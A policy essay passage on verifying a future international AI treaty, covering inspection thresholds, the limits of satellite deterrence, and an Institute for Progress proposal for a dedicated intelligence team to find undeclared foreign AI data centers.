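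How certain a government needs to be is partly a political decision. War on the Rocks describes the failure of talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they later signed did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks to verify. Under an AI treaty, governments would similarly have to decide when suspicion is strong enough to demand an inspection. If they acted whenever they were 80% sure, about one accusation in five would be wrong. Waiting until they were 99% sure would mean fewer false accusations but might give a real project time to finish.

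Being seen may not stop the owner. *Militaries of the World, China Too Can See You Coming* argues that satellite images don't deter great powers from doing what they think they must, citing China's actions in the South China Sea and Russia's in Ukraine. A small country that depends on imported chips has more to lose from exposure. A great power might admit that the data center exists and keep using it.

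Other governments may also have reasons to keep quiet. An intelligence service that finds a site may prefer to watch it and protect its sources, as Western services did for three years at Fordow. Outsiders would then be unable to tell whether the service had noticed the site.

### The proposal for dedicated monitoring

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends in a 2026 report on automated AI research that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring foreign AI computing. The agencies would try to learn where competitors have large numbers of chips and how those competitors use them. They would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and information about the chip supply chain. IFP compares this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material to support IAEA investigations.

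IFP argues that technical verification works only for computers that inspectors know about, so each party to an agreement needs confidence that the other has no large undeclared data centers. It adds that governments or companies may want an agreement before the technical tools are ready. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use AI chips.

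The proposed permanent team, responsible for every region, would address the weakest part of the detection model by making it less likely that nobody is watching a given country. If the team cut that chance from 20% to 5%, the chance of detection within two years in the worked example would rise from 73% to 87%, even with the same satellites. The benefit would be much smaller if the team spent nearly all its time on China, which analysts already watch.

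Baker and colleagues also recognise that national monitoring is hard for other countries to verify. A government that accuses a rival on the basis of secret intelligence may persuade only its allies. Once open-source analysts know which place to examine, they could help by publishing images that anyone can check.

The agencies could test such a team before they needed it. They could choose unannounced commercial data centers, give the team only the name of a region, and record how many it found, how long it took and how many other buildings it mistook for data centers. Including some regions with no data centers would make false alarms easier to measure. The team could also review every small economy's imports of computers, transformers and generators once a year, which would cost little.
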